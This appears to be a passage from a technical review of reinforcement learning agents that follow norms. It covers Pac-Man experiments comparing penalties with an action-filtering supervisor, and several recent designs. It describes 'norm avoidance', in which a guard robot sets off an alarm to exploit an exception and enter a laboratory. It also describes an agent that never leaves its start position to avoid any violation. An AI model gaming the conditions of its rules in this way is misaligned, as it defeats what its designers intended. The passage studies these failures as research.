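Neufeld compared filtering and punishment in a small version of Pac-Man, played on a 5-by-3 grid with 11 food pellets, one ghost and one power pellet. The scoring is the same as in the 2026 Pac-Man study. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games under the duty to be benevolent. Neufeld trained two kinds of agent with penalties, one that added the penalties to the game score and one that put avoiding penalties strictly ahead of scoring. Both learned the same policy, so the table combines them.

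| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No norms | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0.0 |
| Penalties | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Penalties, with permission to eat the ghost | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |

Penalties reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about five-sixths, to 0.142 per game. Most of the remaining violations were avoidable, because turning on the supervisor, which allows a forbidden action only when there is no compliant one, eliminated nearly all of them. They therefore probably reflect imperfect learning rather than a limit on what the penalty could express. With the supervisor on, Pac-Man ate one ghost in 1,000 games (0.001 per game), by accident, when it collided with the ghost just as it reached the power pellet.

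The supervisor by itself prevented every violation, but the agent won far fewer games. The agent had learned to play a game in which it could eat the ghost, so its plans failed when the supervisor blocked that move. The agent trained with penalties had learned a strategy that rarely needed correction.

In the last row, Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, and the results exactly matched those of the agent trained without norms. We would expect this because the permission overrides the only ban, so the prover never finds a violation and the agent never receives a penalty. The test shows that the permission correctly changes the penalties, but it is not a hard test of learning.

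A larger maze with two ghosts provided a harder one. There, the agents estimated the value of an action from a few features of the game instead of storing a separate value for each state. Neufeld permitted them to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one:

| Method | How the agent sees nearby ghosts | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Total number | 0.018 | 0.017 |
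| Supervisor | Total number | 0.831 | 0.0 |
| Penalties | Separate feature for each colour | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The agent trained with penalties ignored the permission at first because its features did not distinguish the ghosts' two colours. The supervisor fully used the permission with the same features, since it received the colours separately. Once Neufeld gave the penalised agent a feature for each colour, it used the permission almost as often as the supervisor did. The original failure therefore came from the agent's description of the state, and the penalties were correct.

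In this maze, the agent that gave strict priority to avoiding violations behaved like the car that never leaves its garage: it stayed where it started, because it could not violate a norm there.

### Recent designs

Several recent systems keep norms or moral reasons outside the cost function and use reinforcement learning to act on them. They differ in where the norms come from and how each system applies them.

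*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) builds an agent that learns its norms from feedback. In the main example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing in its way, and others may have fallen into the water and will drown without help. The agent has a reason to try to rescue anyone in the water and a reason not to push past anyone on the bridge. It stores each reason as a rule that can have exceptions, along with an order of priority for cases where it cannot follow both.

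If the agent ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds a rule. Separate components then implement the duties. A shield can prevent the agent from pushing anyone off the bridge, and a neural network can learn how to rescue someone.

In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned to reason from the judge's feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred. Dargasz also compared it with an agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards, and tested it with random events and in a larger environment. Because the judge was a rule-based program, the tests show that an agent can learn rules from consistent feedback, but not how it would respond to human judges who disagree or change their minds.

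Dargasz objects that reward-based methods tend to judge an action purely by its consequences. But a fixed order of priority can give consequences too little weight. If rescuing people has priority over not pushing them, the agent should push someone off the bridge to attempt a rescue, whether the chance of success is 90% or 1%. A cost function that weighs expected harm would distinguish the two cases.

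*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) starts from norms that several stakeholders provide, such as a car's user, its manufacturer and the police. In the paper's analogy, the agent is Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a set of advisers is Jiminy Cricket. For each norm, such as a ban on speeding, the advisers have a graph of arguments about whether it applies. One argument might be that an emergency justifies an exception, and another might defeat it because the emergency is over. The system works out which arguments prevail in the current state and uses the result to train the agent.

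Alcaraz measured the agent's rewards and violations during training in several versions of a taxi game. People often have to write arguments by hand, so the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. It compares the algorithm's accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets.

The thesis also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the conditions under which a norm stops applying. For example, the guard robot set off the alarm so that it could enter the laboratory and charge its battery. Because the exception itself is flawed, the robot's instructions would allow this whether a designer wrote them as costs or stored them in a norm base. Alcaraz tested ways to reduce norm avoidance in situations that differed in whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether the agent could also reach its goal without breaking any norm.

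Adam and Eiter (2025) propose policy fixes, which change as few of a trained agent's decisions as possible to make it comply with norms. They treat finding a fix as a planning problem in answer-set programming, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the original method used agents that store a value for every state and action, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues later extended it to neural networks. Both groups tested their methods on Pac-Man.

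A policy fix could avoid the problem of the car and the private road because it plans ahead. But planning requires an abstract model of the environment, which the supervisor does not need. Neufeld and colleagues add that both versions handle only maintenance obligations, which require something to stay true until a deadline. The duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 is an achievement obligation, so neither version can handle it.

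### The price of a separate norm base

Consulting a norm base takes time whenever the agent acts. In early Pac-Man tests of the supervisor, the prover took about 1 millisecond on average and at most 97 milliseconds. When no compliant action existed, scoring the alternatives took about 46 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter in Pac-Man, where the theories rarely contained more than 50 rules, but a car on a busy road might need far more rules and have less time.

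Putting norms into the cost function moves most of this work to training. In their 2026 Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues needed about five hours on one processor core to train an agent for 20 million steps. To choose penalties, they trained five agents for each of 100 combinations, which takes about 2,500 hours of processor time for a norm base that needs 20 million steps per agent. Changing the norms could require a new search. With the supervisor, a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent, although the results on the small grid suggest that an agent unprepared for the new norms may perform badly.

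Both approaches depend on labels. The prover can apply a rule about scared ghosts only if the scared ghosts are labelled. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels. But if the detector mistakes a cyclist for a lamp post, the prover's conclusions will rest on a false fact, even though its reasoning is valid.

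The norms can also be wrong. In one experiment, the supervisor's designers tried to keep Pac-Man from eating ghosts by banning it from the areas around the power pellets, which make ghosts edible. Those areas also contained food that Pac-Man needed to eat to win. It obeyed the ban, ate no ghosts and lost all 1,000 games. When the designers banned it only from the cells containing power pellets, it ate no ghosts but won 13.9% of its games.
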